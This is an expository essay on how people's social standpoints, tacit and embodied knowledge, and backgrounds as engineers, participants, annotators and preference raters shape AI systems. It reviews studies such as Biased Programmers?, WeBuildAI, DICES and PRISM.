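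Social location alone can still have an effect. Wylie describes how the first generations of archaeologists in which more than 20% were women brought questions about women and gender into a field that had ignored them. Yet nearly half of the people at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any link with feminism. Social location can also limit what people know. A worker in a Mexican border factory may know exactly how managers get more work out of each shift, but not why the company moved the factory there.

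If Harding and Wylie are right, the people affected by an AI system can contribute most during its design. A wheelchair user who asks at that stage what happens when a lift fails can change every route the program later proposes. If she only approves routes one at a time, she may never get to raise the question. The argument doesn't imply that she will predict journey times better than the program, or that she can speak for all wheelchair users. Someone in a powered chair may not notice a slope that exhausts a person who pushes by hand.

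A language model can miss what people of some standpoints know even if, as a sceptic may reply, it has learned from text by people of every standpoint. Harding's argument doesn't rule out learning from such text in principle, since she allows outsiders to start from lives they have not lived. But Collins notes that much Black feminist thought was oral, the work of mothers, teachers, musicians and preachers, so a model trained on text will have missed a good deal of it. A model that can explain the problem of broken lifts when asked may also fail to mention it otherwise, whereas Harding expects thinking that starts from marginal lives to raise questions nobody else has asked.

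### Knowledge that depends on having a body

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) connects social position with the body. She defends "the view from a body" against the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere. Her argument also applies to a camera on a hospital ceiling, because somebody chose where to put it and what it should record.

Suppose a nurse looks at a patient whose pulse, temperature and blood pressure are all normal, and says that he looks wrong. She may be unable to say why. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this *tacit knowledge*, and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a familiar face in a crowd, for example, without being able to explain how. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned similar observations against the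 artificial intelligence of his day. Part of the case went like this:

1. Experts rely on cues and habits that they cannot state as rules.
2. A computer can only have the knowledge that somebody states as rules.
3. A computer therefore cannot have this part of an expert's knowledge.

The second premise was true of the programs Dreyfus criticised but is false of machine learning. Programs now learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs instead of following written rules. They could learn to spot an ominous pallor in the same way if hospitals filmed their patients and noted who later got worse. Software can learn what experts can't put into words, provided someone records what the experts are responding to.

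Dreyfus also argued that a body with needs and skills makes some things stand out as relevant. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch took a related view in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), treating perception as something animals do rather than a picture they receive. They cite an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in which one kitten walked about and pulled another in a basket. Although both saw much the same things, the kittens that had walked behaved normally afterwards, while those that had ridden bumped into objects and fell over edges.

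The kittens needed sight to move around, so the experiment has little bearing on a task like reading a scan, where radiologist and software receive the same image and neither has to move. It is more relevant to the nurse, who presses the patient's skin, helps him sit up, asks about his daughter and notices whether his answer makes sense. She uses each observation to decide what to try next. An AI system with only a fixed camera can do none of this, although one that could request tests or control a robot might also learn from its own actions.

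When the nurse is right and the monitor is wrong, she may have had more evidence or made better use of the same evidence. A hospital could find out which by giving the same video to the software and to a second nurse who never enters the room. If both spot the problem, the monitor lacked the relevant evidence. If only the second nurse spots it, she has a skill that the software lacks. If neither does, being in the room probably mattered. The hospital would also have to count the times when a nurse worried and nothing happened, because people tend to remember the worries that proved right.

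### A fact that the formula lacks

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the simplest advantage a person can have over a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person will ignore the formula, however good its record, because it could not take broken legs into account.

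This *private information* helps only if three things are true:

- The person knows something that the formula does not include.
- That fact has a strong bearing on the outcome.
- The person can tell a real exception from a detail that merely seems important.

Meehl favored formulas, and his followers think people see far too many exceptions like the broken leg. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout (2005) propose a "Golden Rule" that, given the same evidence, a statistical formula predicts at least as reliably as human experts, and usually more so. Their main support is a 1996 review of 136 studies by William Grove and Meehl. The formula clearly did better in 64 studies, the two were roughly tied in another 64, and the experts did better in only 8. Grove and Meehl attributed those eight to a mix of chance and the extra information that the experts had.

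Even direct physical experience of the thing being judged may not improve a decision. Bishop and Trout mention a formula that used the age of mature red Bordeaux and the weather in its growing season to predict its auction price. The formula accounted for 83% of the variation in prices and predicted them better than expert tasters did. The comparison does not show whether adding the tasters' scores would have improved the formula.

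Language models weaken one part of Meehl's case. A formula from the 1950s had no input for a broken leg, but anyone can tell a chatbot about one, and it will probably draw the right conclusion. A person can therefore contribute by supplying a fact instead of making the final decision, much as the radiologists did when researchers entered the radiologists' answers into the tumour model. For example, the wheelchair user can report the broken lift and let the program find another route.

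This works only if she realises that the program has no information about the lift. She must also be able to put the fact into words, which is why tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. The nurse cannot explain what is wrong with her patient, but she can at least press a button marked "worried", and with enough past cases a system could learn how much weight to give her worry.

### What models recover without a body

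If some understanding depends on having a body, a model trained on text should do worst on concepts tied to sensation and movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 4,442 words. Thousands of people had already rated such words for two large databases, including how exciting a word was, how much they experienced what it referred to by smell, and how much they used their hands or feet in dealing with it. The researchers gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

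They then asked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as two people agreed with each other. The table counts the features on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse:

| Type of feature | GPT-4 | Other three models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly bodily (such as pleasantness, size or excitement) | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses (such as smell, touch or sight) | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
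| Movement (such as hands, feet or torso) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The results fit the prediction, but GPT-4 did surprisingly well for a system without a body. On touch, sight and the use of the hands, it agreed with individual people more closely than they agreed with one another. However, individual ratings vary a lot, and a model that gives roughly the average answer will be fairly close to everybody, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In another analysis, Xu and colleagues compared which words people and models treated as similar. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for features that are not directly bodily, but about 0.21 lower for movement.

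The researchers suggest that the gap in movement may exist because people rarely describe their movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on actually moving. More detailed descriptions could close the gap if the first explanation is right, but probably not if the second is.

Training models on images as well as text seems to bring them closer to people on features connected with sight, including how easily one can picture a thing and how much one experiences it by touch. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on both, generally came closer to people on these features than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text. How strongly a feature is connected with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini. The newer models differed in other ways too, so the images may not explain all of the improvement.

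The study's 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, suggested that partial access to the senses might be enough to form human-like concepts. Research that Xu and colleagues cite offers some support for this. In that research, people born with little or no sight understood colour words much as sighted people do, presumably in large part through language.

All four models are now several generations old, and later results are mixed. In *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes research that had models pick the odd one out of three objects and found that they sorted objects in a largely human-like way. But *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent difference between people and 21 recent models on abstract concepts. Its researchers repeated two experiments in which participants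 list the properties of a concept. For abstract nouns, people mention bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. The researchers did, however, find features related to these kinds of experience inside Google's Gemma models.

A difference in tasks may explain why GPT-4 still scored perfectly on features such as pleasantness and excitement. Xu and colleagues named a feature and asked for a rating, whereas people listing properties decide for themselves what to mention. A model may therefore have information about bodily experience but output it only when prompted, which would matter in a team that relies on its members to raise points nobody has asked about.

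These studies support the claim that people and models differ, but they do not measure mistakes in decisions. A model could give perfect ratings for how gas smells and still be unable to smell a leak. Its errors about how people use their torsos are also unlikely to matter when it assesses a loan application.

### Whose perspective a model can borrow

Models also resemble some people more than others. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to psychological questions with data from many countries. The models most resembled people from societies that psychologists call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The more a population differed from these societies, the less the models resembled it, with a correlation of −0.70.

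A Western engineer who reviews a model's decisions may therefore think more like the model than a reviewer from rural Kenya would, and share more of its blind spots. This is an inference, because Atari and colleagues measured psychological similarity, not whether people and models make the same errors.

In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) put questions from the World Values Survey to five models. The models least aligned with WEIRD values gave more culturally varied answers, but those answers conflicted with human rights principles slightly more often. Whether moving away from Western answers improves a model depends partly on the values used to judge it.

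A developer who wants other perspectives could instruct a model to answer as a 70-year-old farmer or a wheelchair user. This is called *persona prompting*, and it costs far less than recruiting real people. James Bisbee and colleagues tested it in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) by having ChatGPT answer as American survey respondents, based on their profiles, and rate their feelings towards political and social groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the answers varied less than real people's did. The relationships between people's backgrounds and their opinions also often differed from those in the real data, and small changes in wording altered the results.

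In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) explain why this might happen. Online text seldom states who wrote it, so a model asked to speak as a blind person may draw on what sighted people have written about blindness. Training also rewards likely answers, which makes members of a group sound more alike than they are. The researchers found both problems when they compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 people.

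Models can exaggerate real patterns as well. Children tend to learn concrete words earlier than abstract ones, and some models overstate how strong such links are, according to Asia Research News in *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?*

A developer with no access to wheelchair users may get useful ideas from a model imitating one, and newer models may imitate people better than those in these tests. But matching survey averages is a poor test of what standpoint theorists hope for, because surveys cover only questions that somebody has already thought to ask. A hundred personas run on one model may also share its mistakes, even if they seem to disagree.

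### What the arguments predict

A person should improve an AI system's decisions when she has relevant information that the system lacks and can either act on it well or pass it on. Judges who meet defendants in person, for example, have extra information, but it could mislead them as easily as help them. Any benefit should shrink as designers add the missing information to the system. If a nurse remains just as helpful after the software receives video, sound and her notes, private information was not the reason she helped. People whose lives are poorly represented in the training data should have more to add than people whose views the model already reproduces, but only where the difference is relevant to the decision.

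None of the three arguments predicts a gain from a person who looks at the same image or row of numbers as the software and knows nothing else relevant. Such a person could still help by processing the evidence differently, as people did in Steyvers and colleagues' photograph experiment, but a second program of a different kind might also do this.

A person who contributes a new concern instead of a new fact may even seem to do harm. If the wheelchair user persuades the designers to avoid stations with unreliable lifts, the program's routes will become slower on average, which makes the program worse by the designers' original measure of minutes saved.

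## Studies of who builds AI systems

If people's backgrounds affect what they notice, engineers with different backgrounds might build different systems from the same materials. This is hard to check in industry, where a company usually has only one team build each product. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues avoided this problem in *Biased Programmers?* (2020) by giving about 400 machine learning engineers the same assignment.

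### Four hundred versions of one program

Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of personal details found in a job application. The people had taken part in an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew their actual scores. Every program made predictions for 20,000 people it had not seen in training, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. About four fifths of the engineers attended a machine learning bootcamp at a university, where the assignment counted towards their grades. The rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average.

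The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skewed | None |
| 2 | Representative | None |
| 3 | Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Skewed | The reminder, plus a jargon-free paper on correcting for skewed samples |

The experiment's entry in a public trial register, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes the skewed data as a sample of people who fit the stereotype about who is good at maths. A program trained on such a sample would underestimate how well women do at maths. Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards. Some students needed higher accuracy than others to pass, and some earned more extra credit for the same improvement.

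The researchers measured bias by comparing the predictions with the real scores. They also audited each program by giving it pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, so any difference between the two predictions was due to gender alone.

Biased data caused most of the bias. Unexpectedly, about a third of the benefit of better data arose because engineers who had it worked harder and responded more to the rewards. The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias, but most who received it didn't follow its advice and ended up with worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder.

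Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence of less biased code from women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a psychological test of implicit bias about gender and careers. But engineers from the same demographic group, especially those of the same gender, tended to make similar errors. Men's and women's programs were about equally accurate, but two men's programs were more likely to be wrong about the same people than a man's and a woman's were. Averaging the predictions of a man's and a woman's programs therefore worked better than averaging those of two men's.

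This is the familiar benefit of averaging different errors. If two programs are equally accurate and neither tends to guess high or low, averaging their predictions multiplies the mean squared error by (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correlation is 0.9 for programs written by two men and 0.7 for programs written by a man and a woman. Averaging then reduces the mean squared error by 5% for the two men's programs and by 15% for the mixed pair's.

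In their four-page summary, the researchers call the information from a mixed pair "uncorrelated" but do not give the size of the gain. If the error correlation were zero, averaging would halve the mean squared error. That is hard to believe, because a maths score depends partly on things that no job application contains, so nearly every program will underestimate somebody who does far better than their details suggest.

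Averaging cannot correct shared mistakes, so if skewed data lead both programs to underestimate women by ten points, their average will too. The experiment suggests that a mixed set of engineers can produce more accurate predictions, but not fairer ones. The technology news site VentureBeat had to correct the headline and text of its report on the experiment, and the web address still contains the claim that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias. Even the corrected report concludes that diverse teams make "compounding biases" less likely, which goes further than the finding about errors.

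Both halves of the result are weaker than the random assignment might suggest, because the engineers' gender was not randomly assigned. The men and women may have differed in experience or in the methods they had learned, which could explain why their programs made different errors. Only 29% of the engineers (roughly 115) were women and about 5% (roughly 20) were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a small difference in bias. The public text of the trial's registration mentions comparing programmers from typical and atypical groups, but not error correlation or averaging. The researchers may have noticed the pattern in the errors after seeing the data instead of predicting it, so it needs to be replicated, and no later experiment appears to have done so.

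The engineers also worked separately, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. A team that has to agree on a single program might lose the benefit, for instance if everyone adopts the most confident member's method.

The researchers had already decided what to predict, which data to provide and how to measure success. Harding's argument about marginalised lives concerned the questions people ask, so she would expect an engineer's background to matter most in those decisions. An engineer who thought that maths scores were a poor basis for hiring could not act on that view. The experiment is therefore a poor test of standpoint theory, but it is evidence against the simpler and more common idea that hiring engineers from under-represented groups will by itself make a program fairer when the data stay the same.

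### Choosing what to build

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on an earlier stage of development, when a team decides which features a system should have. They asked 54 software engineering students to work in random pairs on an imaginary AI system for approving bank loans. Each pair discussed 24 proposed features, such as flagging applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny, and rated each one from 1 (do not build) to 4 (top priority). Three reviewers had already agreed that eight of the features promoted fairness, eight put it at risk and eight were neutral.

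After the task, the students privately answered questions about their backgrounds. The researchers then compared 13 pairs that had at least one LGBTQIA+ member with 14 pairs in which both members were heterosexual:

| Average per pair | Pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rejected (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
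| Sum of the two rows above (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair features rejected or risky ones given top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The claim in the paper's title is stronger than these figures can support. The two groups' totals differ by less than half a feature out of 16, and the researchers ran no statistical tests because the sample was small. The gap in the last row may not exist. If every pair rated every feature, the other published averages imply about 2.2 such mistakes per pair in both groups.

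Pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member rejected more of the risky features but were also less likely to give top priority to the fair ones. They may have been quicker to recognise harm, or they may have given lower ratings to everything. Their ratings of the neutral features could help tell these explanations apart, but the researchers left those ratings out of their comparison.

The researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after the task, because it divided them into groups of similar size. They had good ethical reasons not to ask students about it beforehand, but choosing among several characteristics afterwards makes it more likely that a pattern will appear by chance. Their definition also counts a pair of two LGBTQIA+ students as diverse, so it measures whether at least one member had a certain kind of experience, not whether the two members differed.

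The students' written explanations are more informative than the scores. Pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member often mentioned inclusion, while the other pairs wrote more about profit, technical needs and the law, although they also rejected features they considered discriminatory. This fits the claim that people with different life experiences notice different things. Nobody built the loan system, so we don't know whether noticing those things would have made it better.

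### What developers say about their teams

Professional developers tend to be more confident about the benefits. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026), 25 people at a software company with offices in Brazil and Portugal described their work on four AI projects. One project translated Brazilian Sign Language. One participant said that having a deaf colleague "completely changed the way we worked". Another said the colleague's presence led the team to reconsider how people would interact with the system, instead of treating accessibility as a detail. In another example, a team revised its training images to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin, because standard models had failed to represent them.

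Several participants described diversity as a safeguard against bias. A second paper, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), lists a team of similar people as one of six warning signs, or "smells", a term taken from "code smells", which programmers use for signs that a piece of code may cause trouble later. The dates, projects and participants' characteristics match so closely that the two papers almost certainly draw on the same 25 people, so they should not count as independent support for each other. The second paper adds observations of the company's online discussions and some documents from one project.

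Four of the six warning signs are technical: an oversimplified picture of where the system will operate, unbalanced data, unsuitable performance measures and unsystematic testing. One participant warned that a model can reach 90% accuracy while getting an entire category wrong. For example, if 90 of 100 pictures show light-skinned people, a program could fail on the other ten and still score 90%. Somebody from the neglected group might spot this sooner, but so might any engineer who routinely checks results for each group separately. Some of what developers credit to a diverse team could therefore come from ordinary engineering skill.

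Interviews cannot separate these explanations because they include no comparison. Nobody built the same sign-language translator without the deaf colleague, so it is unknown what that team would have missed or what it would have learned from outside testers. Interviewees may also remember objections that helped a project better than those that wasted time, and they cannot report a bias that the whole team overlooked.

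The setting may have encouraged favourable answers too. The researchers asked about diversity in connection with reducing bias, and they knew who the participants were. No participant reported conflict or tension, although other research on diverse software teams has found both. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given answers that seemed socially acceptable.

The interviews still show how a benefit could arise. The deaf colleague's contribution resembles that of the wheelchair user who knows how it feels to get stranded, and it is directly relevant to the system's purpose. To measure its effect, a company could give three teams the same brief. One would have a deaf member, another would consult deaf people at set points, and the third would do neither. Deaf users could then try all three systems without knowing which team had built which. If the first two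 systems were equally good and better than the third, the company would know that the team needed information from deaf people but did not necessarily need a deaf member to get it.

Studies of publication records cover more teams but measure success less well. *Decoding Patterns of Data Generation Teams for Clinical and Scientific Success* (2025) covers 1,699 teams that wrote papers about datasets. Teams with a higher proportion of women had more scientific impact and more influence on clinical research. Racially diverse teams received more citations, but teams with more Asian, Black or Hispanic members received fewer. The researchers suggest this last pattern may reflect bias in publishing. If so, citations partly measure how other scientists treat a team, and are weak evidence of whether its data led to better decisions.

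### Turning people's views into a rule

Developers can also learn from people without hiring them. The research institute Data & Society (2023) describes online benefit systems that left older people, people on low incomes and people who did not speak English struggling to claim what they needed. It argues that testing the systems with users could have avoided this. Testing would probably have revealed the problem, but the agency in its example also had too few staff to help people use the system, and testing would not have fixed that.

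In *participatory design*, the people a system will affect help to design it. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) took this unusually far by letting people build the decision rule themselves. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, an organisation in Pittsburgh that passes donated food to charities. When a shop offers surplus food, somebody has to decide which charity gets it. Delivering to the nearest one saves the volunteer driver time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people. The choice depends mostly on values, so it has no ground truth.

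For an earlier project on the same algorithm, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had interviewed staff, donors and volunteers, among others. WeBuildAI went on to turn such people's opinions into a working rule in four steps:

1. Each participant considers pairs of possible recipients that differ in travel time, local poverty, how recently they received food and so on, and chooses which should get the donation.
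2. A program learns from these choices how the participant weighs each factor. Participants can also write their own scoring rule and keep whichever version represents them better.
3. When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients.
4. A voting method combines the rankings into a list of recommendations, and a member of staff makes the final choice.

The voting method is the *Borda count*, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With three options, the top one gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. Here is an invented example with three voters:

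| Possible recipient | Driver's model | Charity worker's model | Staff member's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church, 5 minutes away | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shelter, 15 minutes away | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Food pantry in a poor district, 30 minutes away | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The shelter wins, even though only one of the three models ranks it first, because none ranks it last. If the charity worker's vote counted three times as much as the others', the food pantry would win by 7 points to 6. The result therefore depends on how much weight each group gets as well as on what its members think. Data about travel times and poverty can't determine the right weights.

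A summary of *WeBuildAI* by the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, reports that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs. The process also improved procedural fairness, the fairness of how a decision is made. Lee and colleagues add that it improved the distribution of the food and exposed inconsistencies in the organisation's earlier decisions.

It is less clear how much of the improvement in distribution came from participation. An algorithm evaluates every charity each time, whereas busy staff may keep calling the same few. Engineers might have produced much the same improvement by writing their own rule that included local poverty. Only a comparison with such a rule could show what the participants' views contributed to the distribution. Their contribution to procedural fairness is clearer, because having a say was part of what made the procedure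 fairer.

*Co-designing algorithms for governance* describes a project on supplies for refugee camps in which knowledge from people in the field changed an algorithm at several stages, from the choice of data to its use in practice. This knowledge also helped to prevent the algorithm from reinforcing biases and made its estimates easier for users to understand. But it was still unclear whether the camps received better service.

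### Consultation without power

Even when participants change a system, they may have no say in the decisions that matter most to them. Suppose a landlord plans to install facial recognition at the entrance to a block of flats. She asks the tenants how bright the screen should be and where to put the camera, and follows their advice. She never asks whether they want the system, and many do not, but she can still say that tenants helped to design it.

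In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues (2022) warn against "participation-washing", in which a company uses a weaker form of participation to make a project look fair. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or correct a program's mistakes take part in building AI as workers, often without recognition or proper pay. People who attend a workshop are consulted and may give useful advice, but there is no guarantee that anybody will follow it. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected have real influence.

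In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed people who had worked on such projects. They found that developers usually consulted people about their preferences on limited questions and seldom let them help decide what the system was for or whether to build it. The same criticism applies to a developer who invites the public to comment on a chatbot's written principles but alone decides which comments to adopt.

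Defenders of consultation can reply that people do not need power to supply a useful fact, such as the wheelchair user's report of a broken lift. This seems right for facts that the developer wants to know, but less so for unwelcome facts that the developer can ignore, such as evidence that a profitable feature harms people. People may also stop reporting problems if they find that nobody acts on their reports.

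Another reply is that participants can have real power, as they did in WeBuildAI, where their models voted on every donation. This answers part of the criticism, since the participants influenced how to weigh the factors, but 412 Food Rescue still made the final choice in each case and could presumably have stopped using the algorithm.

Ownership gives a community more power than consultation does, because a community that controls its data can refuse particular uses of it. In *Power to the People?*, Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) discuss Māori efforts in New Zealand to develop speech technology for their own language while keeping control of the recordings. But the researchers warn that participation does not solve every problem and that companies can use it for their own purposes.

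Giving participants more power also raises the question of who they are. Twenty volunteers at a workshop have no mandate from the other people the system affects, and people with time to attend may not be typical of that group. A majority of the volunteers can also outvote the one person the system would harm. Critics of consultation could accept all this and reply that a company's engineers have no mandate either.

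The criticism is strongest on questions of value, where having a say is part of what makes a decision acceptable. It does not show that giving participants more power makes systems more accurate. A community might reasonably accept a less accurate system in order to control it.

### When AI systems help to build AI

AI systems can now help build other AI systems, and companies want them to do more of this work. In 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One way to measure what people still contribute would be to count how often they have to step in while AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) do research.

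Human intervention can mean restarting a crashed program, correcting a statistical error, refusing a dangerous request or pointing out that the agent is answering the wrong question. Counting interventions would not distinguish between these, though only the last looks much like a difference in perspective, and even then a different AI model might have raised the same point.

Experts' verdicts on finished research can be just as ambiguous. Suppose agents study a question that a group of researchers has already studied, and those researchers reject the result. They might have found a technical flaw, which would mean the agents lacked skill, or they might consider the work correct but pointless, which would mean the agents lacked something closer to a researcher's sense of what matters. The researchers might also prefer their own approach.

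Even a fair comparison of people and agents would not show what a team of both could achieve, just as a doctor's score and a model's score do not determine how well they will do together.

An experiment could separate the effect of diverse perspectives from those of skill and supervision by giving the same research questions to three groups of AI agents. One group would work alone, one would have its plans reviewed by a different AI model, and one would have its plans reviewed by pairs of people. The human reviewers would be equally skilled and spend equal time on the task, but only half of the pairs would share a background. Independent experts would judge the finished research without knowing who had reviewed the plans. Skill could still explain any advantage of human review over model review, but it would be a much less likely explanation for an advantage of pairs with different backgrounds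 over pairs with the same one.

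## Studies of who labels data and gives feedback to models

The people who label examples and compare a model's answers have less say than its engineers over what to build, but their judgements directly affect its behaviour through labels, preference ratings and written principles.

If a developer labels toxic comments by majority vote, a program trained on those labels learns the majority's view. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that keeping each annotator's answer does not solve this problem by itself. Training reduces the program's average error, so a program that gives one answer per comment still leans towards the largest group. They cite a toxicity task on which a program's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once researchers took proper account of annotators outside the majority. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

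When raters choose between a chatbot's answers, a second program, the *reward model*, learns from their choices to give every answer a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the two scores. If 70% of raters prefer A, the formula fits best when a exceeds b by about 0.85. The gap is the same whether 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, or everybody is undecided and picks A seven times in ten. The scores therefore keep no trace of a 30% minority with a firm view, and further training pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone.

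Written principles let people state a rule once instead of rating thousands of answers. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model compares pairs of answers according to a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model's choices then replace those of human raters in training.

### Ten raters and one remark

A group can lose its say when data is labelled. For example, ten annotators might rate a remark from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with a score of 1 or more counting as toxic. Three of them belong to the group the remark targets, and each gives it a 3. The other seven each give it a 0.

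| Method | Calculation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 of 10 say "toxic" | Not toxic |
| Average | (3 × 3 + 7 × 0) / 10 = 0.9 | Not toxic |
| Average of a jury with 6 of its 12 seats for the targeted group | (6 × 3 + 6 × 0) / 12 = 1.5 | Toxic |

The last row assumes the extra jurors would rate the remark the same way people like them did. Averaging takes account of how strongly people feel. If the three had given the remark a 4, the average would have risen to 1.2, changing the label, while the majority vote would have stayed the same. The jury reaches a different label only because the developer decided to give the targeted group half the seats.

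Few projects have even ten raters per item. The usual number is three to five, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). If a developer picked five of these ten people at random, a majority would call the remark toxic only if the five included all three members of the group, which would happen one time in twelve. In a large pool where the group makes up 13% of annotators, about half of all remarks would go to five raters with no members of the group.

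### How much raters differ

The choice of raters matters only if people from different groups rate differently. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words. Participants also filled in questionnaires about their beliefs.

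Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, a fairly small standardised difference of 0.30. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these posts, with a correlation of −0.51. Beliefs therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in the offensiveness ratings, compared with only 1% or 2% for race.

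A developer who recruits annotators by race alone would therefore miss most of the difference in perspective. Standpoint theorists would expect this, because they distinguish a social location from a standpoint. The comparison between race and beliefs somewhat overstates the importance of beliefs, because a person who denies that racism is a problem has almost answered the question about the posts.

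Sap and colleagues also expected white participants to find the posts in African American English more offensive than Black participants did, but they found no reliable difference. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservative participants rated posts in this dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did.

Aroyo and colleagues collected far more opinions on each item by having 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which somebody had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They dropped 19 of the 123 for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Such checks are necessary, but they could remove somebody who sincerely considered every conversation safe. In a separate set, 990 conversations each received 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

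A safety specialist had also labelled each conversation, and five others had checked the label. The specialist's label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. The specialist rated the conversation unsafe and the crowd rated it safe in 30% of them, and the reverse happened in 4%. Replacing the specialist with a majority vote of a large, mixed crowd would therefore have relaxed the standard considerably. That might correct excessive caution among specialists, or it might let through dangers that only a specialist recognises. The specialists also helped to write the rating guidelines, so part of the gap may reflect their knowledge of company policy.

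For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many on controversial topics. At the start of each conversation, they rated up to four answers from different models.

The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Mistral-7B placed seven ranks higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B placed seven ranks lower among those from Asia. Some of this variation is probably chance, since even random samples of 100 participants produced noisy rankings in which the top ten models were hard to tell apart.

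They also tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. Groups of American participants picked their favourite, and the researchers looked up how other people had rated it. Choices by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than choices by a representative 100. Choices by 100 white participants suited the population slightly better on average but left non-white participants worse off. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model in the American sample was people's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

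### Different raters, similar answers

Recruiting diverse raters achieves little if they all have to choose between similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four answers shown are secular, a religious rater can only pick the one she dislikes least, and the reward model doesn't learn that she wanted a religious answer.

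The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that the team selected to express different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Their preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of the models' answers covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

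Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could overcome this. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of answers that PRISM's participants had seen and always choose the more traditional one, as if every rater held traditional values. They did the same for secular values and two others. Models trained on these choices hardly changed, and those whose internal numbers the researchers had adjusted beat the original models only about half the time. The team next told a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" and repeated the experiment with those. The adjusted models now beat the originals roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

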